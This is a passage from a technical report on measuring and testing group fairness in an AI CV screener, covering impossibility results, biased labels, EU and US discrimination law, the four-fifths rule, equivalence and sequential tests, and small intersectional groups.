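Disparities at different stages of a hiring process can also cancel out. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy entries. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, even though there were substantial disparities within the process. A provider should therefore choose the strata and stages before the test, because otherwise it could keep splitting and pooling the data until the gap disappeared.

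### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose a group has *N* members and a share *p* of them is qualified. Researchers call *p* the base rate. The screener selects *p* × *N* × TPR qualified people and (1 − *p*) × *N* × FPR unqualified ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision, or PPV, is the qualified share of those selected, so dividing the second number by the first must give (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging this gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

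FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A, half the applicants are qualified, and the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%. In group B, 30% are qualified, and the right-hand side is 0.429 × 0.467 × 0.75 = 15%. Both values match the table.

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, the identity implies that their false positive rates differ. The company can see this by trying to match group B's metrics to group A's.

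| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Group B now | 75% | 15% | 68% | 33% |
| Group B with A's true and false positive rates | 80% | 20% | 63% | 38% |
| Group B with A's true positive rate and precision | 80% | 9% | 80% | 30% |
| Group B with A's selection rate, at best | 100% | 29% | 60% | 50% |

Even if the screener selects every qualified applicant in group B, as in the last row, it must also select 80 unqualified ones to reach the same selection rate.

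Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. If base rates differ between groups and precision is equal, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) cannot both be equal. Perfect prediction is an exception. A screener that never selects an unqualified applicant can also be one, even if it misses some qualified people, because it has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It then only has to miss the same share of qualified people in each group.

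Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for qualified people in both groups, and equal average scores for unqualified people in both groups. A scoring method can satisfy all three only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judgment as well as algorithms.

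With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, qualified applicants average 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B, which is nearly equal. Calibrating group B's scores by lowering them to 0.68 and 0.11 would widen that gap, because its qualified applicants would then average only 0.54. When base rates are equal, a screener can meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but a particular screener may still fail them.

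Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had equal precision for both groups, and other researchers found it well calibrated. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both sides' figures. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. The two sides had chosen different metrics, and their statistics could not show which mattered more.

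According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found conflicts between fairness criteria in the 1970s. The paper proves that when base rates differ between two groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy only one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution of scores in both groups among the qualified and among the unqualified, or the same chance of being qualified at each score in both groups. It also proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, even when base rates are equal. Its definition of fairness is very demanding, though. If applicants in one group listed more hobbies on average, that difference alone would violate one of the possible criteria. The second result is a good reason to distrust a certificate of general fairness,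 but a provider can still check for the few differences that would cause harm.

### How large the trade-offs are

The conflict explains only part of the 17-point gap in selection rates. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. If group B's true and false positive rates rose to match group A's, the different base rates would still leave a 12-point gap. The other 5 points come from treating equally qualified applicants differently, and the company can try to remove them.

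Smola and Smola turn this into a general limit for yes-or-no decisions. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

For the screener, this minimum is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points, while the actual sum is 17 + 5, or 22 points. This limit would therefore allow the screener to become considerably more equal without getting worse at telling qualified from unqualified applicants.

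In tests on COMPAS and two sets of income data, using ten random splits of each, making error rates exactly equal reduced performance only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, compared with an unconstrained system. Whether equal rates are worth this loss depends on the use. Making a cancer test worse for one group seems hard to justify if nobody else benefits, but in hiring, the two groups compete for the same interviews.

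Allowing small differences in the metrics between groups makes the conflict much milder. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates and precision that would satisfy three metrics at once. When the metrics had to be exactly equal across groups, they found feasible combinations only if the groups had equal base rates. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each metric, they found many, even when base rates differed by up to about 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but a 5-point tolerance is fairly loose.

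With the present screener, even if the true and false positive rates differed by 5 points in the direction that helps group B's precision, that precision would reach only 71%, compared with 80% in group A. A more accurate screener could keep the gaps in all three measures within 5 points. For example, if it selected 80% of qualified and 14% of unqualified applicants in group A, and 85% and 9% in group B, the gap in precision would be just under 5 points. Improving accuracy, particularly for the group with the lower precision, can therefore reduce the conflict between the metrics as well as the number of errors.

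Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In the New York employment data, they found them whatever share of people they selected. In data from a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where 40% of rural students and 28% of urban students had the outcome, they found them when selecting between 5% and 90% of students. In the German dataset, where the outcome rates for the two groups were 27% and 9%, they found none. But the search program already knew the true outcomes, so a trained model that has to predict them may not find a fair selection even where one exists.

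*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a common correction, which sets a different cutoff for each group after a model is trained, in eight evaluations from seven data sources. In data on law students, the correction reduced the gap in selection rates from more than 30 points to about one, but two of the three models lost about 15 points of accuracy and the third lost one. Some of that loss probably did not come from the fairness constraint, because the correction also changed the optimization target from overall accuracy to the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases. In three of the four cases where the gap was under 5 points before the correction, the correction made it worse.

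In Narla's loan data, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%, although only 20% defaulted. The ratio alone does not show this increase, so a provider that reports a ratio should also report the rates used to calculate it.

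Separate cutoffs also raise a legal problem. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests. In the EU, a lower cutoff for group B could count as direct discrimination against group A. For a CV screener, collecting better information about group B's applicants is a safer way to close the gap.

### Choosing by the harm at stake

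A provider that cannot equalise every metric across groups can start with the most harmful type of error and check which groups it affects most. When a system provides help, such as extra tutoring, the main harm is missing someone who needs it, and Bell and colleagues suggest comparing false negative rates. The false positive rate deserves more weight if the system triggers a punishment or an investigation.

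Philosophers disagree about some of these choices. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty with this metric is that if more of group A's unqualified applicants fall just short of the standard, a screener that applies the same rule to everyone will wrongly select more of them. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) asks whether fairness requires calibration, and defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrongful unless something justifies it.

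For the CV screener, the most serious error is rejecting a qualified applicant, so the true positive rate is the natural metric. Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring, and Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment. Equal selection rates are the better choice if the company does not trust its records of who is qualified.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to incentives, for example by deciding whether to obtain a qualification. A designer can sometimes use these incentives to equalise base rates and reconcile the metrics. But if the standard is generally harder for one group to meet, the groups must face different stakes. In hiring, that could mean rewarding one group more for the same qualification, which few employers could defend.

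### Biased labels and missing people

True positive rates, false positive rates and precision all depend on the label "qualified". If recruiters undervalued group B in the past, some of its labels are wrong, and so are the metrics calculated from them. Suppose the recruiters had wrongly marked 40 qualified applicants in group B as unqualified, and the screener had learned to reject them. Group B would then have 160 qualified applicants instead of 120, and the screener would still have selected only 90 of them. Its true positive rate would be 56% instead of 75%, and the gap to group A would be 24 points instead of 5.

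In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues measured this effect with data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious CVs to 13,371 job openings in the United States. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. The CVs gave younger and older applicants comparable skills, so this difference measured discrimination.

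Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the callbacks. A common remedy, resampling the training data so that both age groups had the same callback rate, appeared to produce a fair classifier. They then corrected the test labels by estimating how much age had affected each applicant's decision and changing the labels with the largest estimated effects until both groups had equal callback rates. Measured against the corrected labels, the resampled classifier still had a disparity of about 10 percentage points. When they also corrected the training labels, disparities were up to 60% lower than with the usual remedies.

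This is strong evidence that biased labels can hide discrimination, but most providers could not copy the method because it relies on knowing that both groups should have the same callback rate. In a real applicant pool, one group may have more experience.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adjusts the data to resemble a world without discrimination. If differences in base rates come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection, the adjustment removes the conflict between group metrics. That assumption is plausible for some labels, such as arrests in heavily policed areas. The adjustment is less helpful where discrimination has left job applicants with worse training, because the employer still needs someone who can do the job now.

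People missing from the data are an even harder problem. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. If a job advert deters people from applying, they appear in none of the metrics. When Sariola and colleagues reintroduced this kind of selection into their data, a classifier that seemed to discriminate against younger applicants in fact discriminated against older ones.

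Comparing selection rates avoids the problem of biased labels, so it makes sense to report them even when the company has chosen another metric. A large gap in selection rates alongside a small gap in true positive rates is a reason to check the labels. However, none of the group metrics shows whether the screener would have treated a particular applicant differently if only that person's group had changed.

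### What discrimination law asks

Under European law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Group metrics are mainly evidence of indirect discrimination. A ratio of 0.66 could help a rejected applicant bring a case, but the employer could still argue that the screener measures skills the job requires.

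Meding finds that the AI Act regulates bias in a system's inputs more than in its outputs. Article 10 requires data to be examined for bias, a term the Act never defines, while Article 15 covers biased outputs only in feedback loops. Meding concludes that people must rely on ordinary discrimination law for the outputs of other high-risk systems.

Meding also reads Article 9's duty to manage risks to fundamental rights as covering discrimination. This reading, together with the technical file's metrics for discriminatory impacts, makes it risky for a provider not to test a system's outputs.

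Passing such tests does not make a system lawful. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes the Act as a product-safety law that regulates technical bias, while existing discrimination law still determines what counts as discrimination. Davis and Schwemer note that legislators dropped a fairness principle that the European Parliament had proposed. They expect any concrete requirements to come from harmonised standards or from related duties, such as transparency and non-discrimination (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026).

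### Should there be a fixed threshold?

A standard could set a threshold, such as a minimum ratio of 0.8 between selection rates. The best argument for one is that providers can otherwise choose whichever metric makes their system look best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The company could advertise a gap of only 5 points in true positive rates and leave out the ratio of 0.66. With a common threshold, customers could also compare products, and small providers would know what they need to achieve.

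A company can sometimes meet a limit on a single bias metric by making its system worse. Suppose the screener had the same error rates for both groups, selecting 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants. The ratio of the groups' selection rates would be 0.76, below a limit of 0.8. If the screener instead selected 30% of unqualified applicants in both groups, the selection rates would be 55% and 45%, and the ratio would pass at 0.82. Adding thresholds for other metrics would not necessarily solve this, because when the groups' base rates differ, there may be no available system that meets them all.

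The common thresholds for bias metrics have little legal authority outside the settings they came from. Narla treats both a difference of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.8 as research conventions. The ratio comes from the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, and US lending law has not adopted it. A universal threshold also fits poorly with the way European courts weigh fundamental rights case by case. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) worry that European standards will be either too vague to guide providers or too rigid for the range of systems and values they must cover. They also question whether technical bodies have the legitimacy to decide such matters.

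A threshold would work better as a trigger for investigation than as proof of fairness. A standard for CV screeners could require every provider to publish the selection rates and error rates for each group, and to explain any ratio of selection rates below 0.8. The company in the example would have to explain its ratio of 0.66. It could attribute 12 points of the 17-point gap to different base rates, provided it could show that its labels were sound.

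## Testing differences between groups

Before the company explains its selection ratio of 0.66, it needs to know how far chance could have moved that figure. The uncertainty around a ratio is lopsided, so statisticians calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale and convert it back. With selection rates *p*_A and *p*_B among *n*_A and *n*_B applicants, the 95% interval for the ratio *r* is

*r* × exp(±1.96 × √((1 − *p*_B)/(*n*_B *p*_B) + (1 − *p*_A)/(*n*_A *p*_A)))

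The square root is 0.0755, and the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.77. The whole interval is below 0.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for missing that threshold. The difference in true positive rates, 80% in group A and 75% in group B, is harder to judge because group B has only 120 qualified applicants.

### Choosing a test

DCI Consulting (2010) names the z-test and Fisher's exact test as the two that analysts most often use to look for adverse impact.

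The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by its standard error, as in the first section. It assumes that applicants are independent and that the groups are large enough for the normal approximation. A common rule of thumb is that each cell of the table should have an expected count of at least five, calculated as if the groups did not differ. In the example, the smallest expected count is about 25, for qualified applicants in group B whom the screener rejected. For two groups, the chi-squared test is equivalent to the z-test.

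Fisher's exact test doesn't use the normal approximation. It holds fixed the size of each group and the total number of people selected, and calculates how often random selection would produce a split at least as unlikely as the real one. Suppose one job attracted 20 qualified applicants, and the screener selected 10 of the 12 from group A but only 3 of the 8 from group B. The z-test gives a significant p-value of 0.035, while Fisher's test gives 0.062, which is not significant. Fisher's result is safer here because the smallest expected count is only 2.8. However, Fisher's test is conservative and misses more real gaps. The choice hardly matters for the 920 qualified applicants in the main example, where the z-test gives 0.21 and Fisher's test gives 0.23.

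A permutation test works for almost any measure, including average scores and positions in a ranking. The tester shuffles the group labels among the applicants thousands of times and recalculates the gap between groups after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. For yes-or-no decisions, using every possible shuffle gives the same p-value as Fisher's exact test. The method assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if group made no difference. If the groups apply for different jobs, that assumption fails, and the tester should shuffle labels only among applicants for the same job.

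The bootstrap produces an interval instead of a p-value. The tester draws applicants at random, with replacement, from each group until the sample matches the group's original size, then recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is convenient for measures without a simple formula, such as conditional demographic disparity. As with single error rates, it is unreliable for small groups. If the screener selected all 12 qualified applicants in a group, every resample would also show 100%, and the interval for that group's selection rate would have no width.

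None of these tests identifies the cause of a gap. For screeners that rank applicants, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes removing what job-related features explain from both the ranking and the group labels, then testing whether the remainders are associated. Ferrara also describes a case that every gap test would miss, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict an applicant's group from each feature's contribution to the decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently in Ferrara's sense. This standard is strict because the second model could also succeed if one group simply had more work experience.

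### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, adopted them with other federal agencies on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

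The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows exceptions to the four-fifths rule. Smaller differences in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. Larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants unusual.

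Without these provisos, the four-fifths rule is a poor basis for decisions. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, which appeared soon after the guidelines, showed that the rule often leads to large errors, both finding an impact where none exists and missing real ones. A companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, gave a simple model for calculating the exact probability of each error. Ferrara similarly criticizes fixed thresholds in AI audits because they give false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones.

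Both errors are easy to reproduce. Suppose a screener's true selection rate is 50% for each group, and it is tested on 40 applicants from group A and 10 from group B. Group B's measured rate will fall below four-fifths of group A's about 26% of the time. With 1,600 and 400 applicants, this would almost never happen. But if the screener selected 50% of those 1,600 and 41% of those 400, it would pass with a ratio of 0.82, even though the p-value for the difference is about 0.001. When selection rates are high, the ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates. A tool that rejects 2% of one group and 18% of another has a ratio of 0.84.

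If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio falls above or below 0.8 about equally often, whatever the sample size. A provider who wants to show that the true ratio is above 0.8 should therefore require the lower confidence limit to exceed 0.8. With a one-sided 95% limit, the screener would have to select at least 178 of the 400 applicants in group B, which gives a measured ratio of 0.89.

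US courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, which often lead to opposite conclusions. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, nearly all police officers of both races had passed a drug test, so the ratio of their pass rates was close to 1, but the difference was statistically significant. The appeals court accepted the significant difference as enough for the first stage of a claim. Raghavan and Kim (2026) stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. They consider it a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny.

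Even its status as federal guidance may soon end. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) still explained how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools under existing law. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (9 June 2026) concluded that the EEOC's rules on validating selection procedures are unlawful. In its view, plaintiffs must prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. According to the Justice Department's summary, the opinion found that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

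The EEOC plans to rescind them too. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, so rejected applicants and state agencies could still bring claims based on unequal outcomes. Employers would lose the accepted method of defending a selection tool, though courts may continue to find it persuasive. A vendor of CV screeners in the United States would be unwise to stop calculating selection rates or to rely on a ratio of 0.81.

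### Showing that a gap is small enough

A significance test assumes that the groups do not differ, so a provider with little data benefits because the test is less likely to detect a gap. An equivalence test assumes that the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the provider needs evidence to reject that assumption. Suppose the company decided before the test to accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that group B trails by 10 points or more, and one against the hypothesis that group A does. The screener passes only if the company rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and 10 points.

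The standard error of the gap, without pooling the groups, is √(0.8 × 0.2/800 + 0.75 × 0.25/120), or 4.2 points. The 90% interval is 5 ± 1.645 × 4.2, which runs from about −2 to 12 points. Because this interval includes 10, the company has not shown whether the screener is acceptable or unacceptable.

The same calculation gives quite different results for the other metrics:

| Metric | Gap | p-value (z-test) | 90% interval | Tolerance of 10 points |
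|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17 points | below 0.001 | 13 to 21 | Exceeded |
| True positive rate | 5 points | 0.21 | −2 to 12 | Undecided |
| False positive rate | 5 points | 0.065 | 1 to 9 | Met |
| Precision | 12 points | 0.002 | 5 to 19 | Undecided |

The true and false positive rates each differ by 5 percentage points between the groups, and neither difference is significant. Only the false positive rate meets the tolerance, because in group B it is calculated from 280 unqualified applicants, while the true positive rate is calculated from only 120 qualified ones. The false positive rate also has the lower p-value, so a reader who looked only at p-values would worry about the wrong metric.

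The two approaches also differ in how often they pass a screener that should fail. If the true gap in true positive rates were 10 points, a significance test on this sample would find no significant difference about 31% of the time. The equivalence test would pass that screener at most 5% of the time. A smaller sample would raise the 31% figure but not the 5% limit.

In very large samples, a gap can be both statistically significant and acceptably small. With 100,000 qualified applicants per group, a difference of half a percentage point would have a p-value of about 0.005, so this screener would fail a significance test even though the confidence interval would lie far inside any sensible tolerance.

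The result depends on the tolerance. The upper limit of the interval is 11.9 points, so the screener fails with the company's tolerance of 10 points but would have passed with 12. A company that chooses its tolerance after seeing the data can always choose one large enough to pass.

### How many applicants it takes

The company can work out in advance how many qualified applicants from group B it needs. If the true gap is *g*, the tolerance is δ and the company wants an 80% chance of passing, then

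*n*_B = *p*_B(1 − *p*_B) / [((δ − *g*)/2.487)² − *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A]

The number 2.487 is the sum of 1.645, for the 5% error rate, and 0.842, for the 80% power. The formula works when the gap is well away from zero. For smaller gaps, the calculation must also include the chance of failing on the other side, as it does in the table below. The table keeps group A's 800 qualified applicants and 80% true positive rate.

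| True gap | Qualified group B applicants for an 80% chance of passing at 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 165 |
| 2 points | 220 |
| 5 points | 920 |
| 6 points | 3,270 |
| 7 points | No number is enough |

In the last row, the uncertainty from group A's 800 qualified applicants alone is too large, so the company would need more people from both groups. With its current 120 from group B, it has only a 30% chance of passing if the true gap is 5 points, and only about a 64% chance even if there is no gap.

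Since 30% of group B is qualified, finding 920 qualified people takes about 3,070 applicants from that group. The company could add these applicants to the 1,600 it already has from group A, for 4,670 in total. If it took a larger random sample of all applicants instead, it would need about 8,700, most of them from group A, where extra data add little.

### What the draft European standard requires

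The choice between these two kinds of test may soon affect compliance for providers in the EU. Standards bodies opened the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, for public comment in October 2026, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the English version with a November date.

Napolitano (2026) describes the draft's main requirements in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses a bias metric and justifies the choice. It must set its error tolerances before testing. All of this forms a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise every metric at once.

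The tests must also require the provider to show that the system is acceptable. An equivalence test does this, unlike a significance test whose null hypothesis is "no difference". If the standard keeps this rule, the company's p-value of 0.23 for the true positive rates would not count as evidence of compliance. The company would have to report that the gap might be as large as 12 percentage points, and then collect more data or improve the screener.

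The draft still lets the provider choose the metric and the tolerance. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the document covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider could therefore specify a tolerance of 20 points and pass easily, although it would have to defend that number to an authority that asked for the file. Fixing the tolerance early stops the provider from adjusting it to the results, but doesn't prevent the provider from choosing one that is too generous.

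The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends it for real-world outcomes. The CV screener's provider would have to test for differences between groups in whom the screener selects, but not in whom recruiters then invite or hire, even if recruiters trust the screener's recommendations more for one group than for another.

### The case against this burden of proof

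The most obvious objection is cost. To reach 920 qualified applicants in group B, the company must find about 2,670 more applicants from that group and have someone judge whether each is qualified. At ten minutes per application, this takes around 445 hours. A large vendor can spread that work over hundreds of customers, but a start-up with two customers may never have received 3,070 applications from group B. The rule could push the start-up out of the market without making anyone's screener fairer.

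Spending more on testing may not help with rare groups. If a group made up 1% of applicants and had the same rates as group B, the company would need a random sample of about 155,000 people for an 80% chance of passing. A strict rule could then tempt providers to leave such groups out of the analysis or choose tolerances too wide to be meaningful.

The rule could also keep a good tool out of use. Employers who cannot buy a screener will keep using recruiters, whom nobody has to test and whose decisions may well show a larger gap between groups.

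These objections are serious, but they mostly concern how strict the rule should be. Either the provider or the applicants must bear the risk of uncertainty about a tool, and applicants can neither test the screener nor choose another one. The provider decides how many people to test, can oversample the smaller group, and needs to test far fewer people if it narrows the true gap. With significance tests, a provider can pass most easily by collecting less data.

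The worry about recruiters has the same answer as for error rates: the provider can measure their gap first and set its tolerance accordingly.

Rare groups need separate treatment because no sample of reasonable size will show whether the system treats them differently. Ferrara calls the range of group sizes too small for a test to detect unfairness the "no-power zone". If "no difference" is the starting assumption, every group in that zone passes by default. It seems better to publish the interval estimate and state that the result is undecided, so that the deployer can decide whether to have people check the screener's rejections for that group.

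### Testing while the data come in

Ordinary significance tests give too many false alarms if a provider tests applicants in batches to save money and stops as soon as the answer seems clear. If the provider runs a test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% when the groups do not differ. With ten batches, it is about 19%. Repeated equivalence tests would likewise pass too many unacceptable screeners.

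Sequential tests correct for the extra looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. With five planned looks, for example, the company could stop only if the p-value fell below about 0.016, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Other designs allow a look after every case.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, built a test of the second type for outside auditors who can submit cases to a system and see only its answers. After each case, the auditor compares two explanations of all the data so far, the best one in which the gap exceeds the tolerance δ and the best one in which it does not:

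Λ = ln(highest likelihood with gap > δ / highest likelihood with gap ≤ δ)

If Λ reaches 2.77, the data are 16 times as likely under a violation as under compliance, and the auditor stops and reports a violation. If Λ falls to −1.56, the data are nearly 5 times as likely under compliance, and the auditor stops and accepts the system. Otherwise the auditor tests another case. If the auditor reaches 4,000 cases or runs out of cases without a verdict, the result is inconclusive.

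For the CV screener's true positive rates, with a tolerance of 10 points, Λ would be about −0.7. The data are only about twice as likely under compliance as under a violation, so the auditor would have to continue testing.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using Californian census data and an older income dataset called Adult. They compared men and women with a tolerance of 5 points and ran each audit 20 times in random order. The table gives the results for the larger of their two basic models:

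| Data and metric | True gap | Average cases tested | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California, true positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The reduction in cases is very large when the gap is far above the tolerance and small when the gap is close to it. A fixed sample of up to 4,000 cases gave the right verdict in 95% to 100% of runs. However, this comparison favors the fixed sample, because in the last row it used all 3,362 available cases. Those same cases defined the right verdict, so the fixed sample could not have been wrong.

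The only outright mistakes came from the smaller model on the Californian data, where the auditor wrongly reported a violation in true positive rates in 2 of 20 runs. The method rightly gave no verdict in most cases where the evidence was weak.

Giving auditors the model's raw scores as well as its decisions sometimes helped. With the scores, the average number of cases for the Californian selection rates fell from 2,349 to 708. For true positive rates on the same data, however, using the scores made most audits inconclusive. Tests on scores also measure the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions.

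The stopping limits come from a simpler classical test, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that the limits guarantee exact error rates in this setting. A provider using the method for a conformity assessment would first need to simulate it with realistic numbers. It would also have to change the limits, because the published ones require much stronger evidence to report a violation than to accept a system. Under the draft standard's burden of proof, acceptance should require the stronger evidence.

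## Groups that are small, overlapping or not recorded

A screener can select people from groups A and B at the same rate and still disadvantage some subgroups within them. Suppose it selects 60% of the men in group A and of the women in group B, but 40% of the women in group A and of the men in group B. If these four subgroups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for men, for women, for group A and for group B, so comparisons on a single characteristic don't show the gap. Testers have to compare combinations of characteristics to find it, and each characteristic they add leaves fewer people in each subgroup.

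### How fast the sample shrinks

Suppose half of group B's 400 applicants are women, a fifth of those women are over 50, and a tenth of the women over 50 have a disability.

| Group | Applicants | Qualified, at 30% | 95% margin for a selection rate of 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 400 | 120 | ±5 points |
| Women in group B | 200 | 60 | ±7 points |
| Women over 50 in group B | 40 | 12 | ±15 points |
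| Women over 50 with a disability in group B | 4 | 1 | Too few to calculate |

If the screener selected one of the last four women, the exact confidence interval for their selection rate would run from 0.6% to 81%. Two sexes, two ethnic groups, three age bands and disability (yes or no) give 24 combinations. Including groups defined by only some of these characteristics, such as all women over 50, brings the total to 107.

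### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a procedure that uses one test for large groups and another for small ones. It compares a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else:

1. The tester counts the people selected and rejected in the subgroup, and those selected and rejected among everyone else.
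2. If all four counts are at least 30, the tester divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error, much like the z-test in the previous section.
3. If any count is below 30, the tester switches to a Bayesian calculation. It adds one imaginary case to each count, which amounts to treating all selection rates as equally likely beforehand. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of selection rates that fit the counts and calculates the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval.
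4. The tester reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

Suppose the screener selected 13 of the 40 women over 50 in group B, or 33%, compared with 47% of everyone else. Because fewer than 30 of these women were selected, the tester uses the Bayesian calculation. The interval for the difference in selection rates runs from about 27 percentage points below the other applicants to 1 point above, so the procedure finds no violation.

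The switch matters most in tiny groups. Ferrara and colleagues calculated both kinds of interval for a model that predicts high incomes on the Adult dataset:

| Subgroup | Members in the test data | Large-sample interval for the gap | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 in the "Other" race category | 2 | −20 to −19 points | −19 to 49 points |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27 to 4 points | −18 to 18 points |
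| White women over 65 | 210 | −18 to −12 points | −17 to −12 points |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13 to −10 points | −13 to −10 points |

The large-sample formula estimates the gap for a group of two girls to within about a point, because the model gave both the same prediction. The bootstrap gave the same absurdly narrow interval. The Bayesian interval is odd too, since it allows for a 49-point advantage. The Bayesian method adds imaginary cases that pull the girls' rate towards 50%, although the model predicts high incomes for only about a fifth of people. In a group this small, the starting assumption largely determines the result.

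Even so, the procedure is more stable than a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times and retrained the model each time. For one small group, a 10-point threshold signalled unfairness in roughly half the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence.

### When no result could show bias

Some groups are so small that a statistical test could not find a disadvantage even if the system rejected every member. Ferrara and colleagues calculate the minimum group size for different rejection rates. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, the smallest group in which the test can find a disadvantage has 35 members, and all of them must be rejected. The system would reject everyone in a randomly chosen group of that size about 2.5% of the time, which is the threshold on each side of a two-sided test at the 5% level.

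The limit depends heavily on the rejection rate. The same calculation gives 71 members if the system rejects 95% of people and 367 if it rejects 99%, a plausible rate for popular jobs. The CV screener rejects only 53%, so five members are enough, but the group of women over 50 with a disability has only four.

These minimums apply only when a system selects no one from the group. If a system selects 10% of applicants overall but only 5% of one group, the group needs about 250 members for an 80% chance of a significant result.

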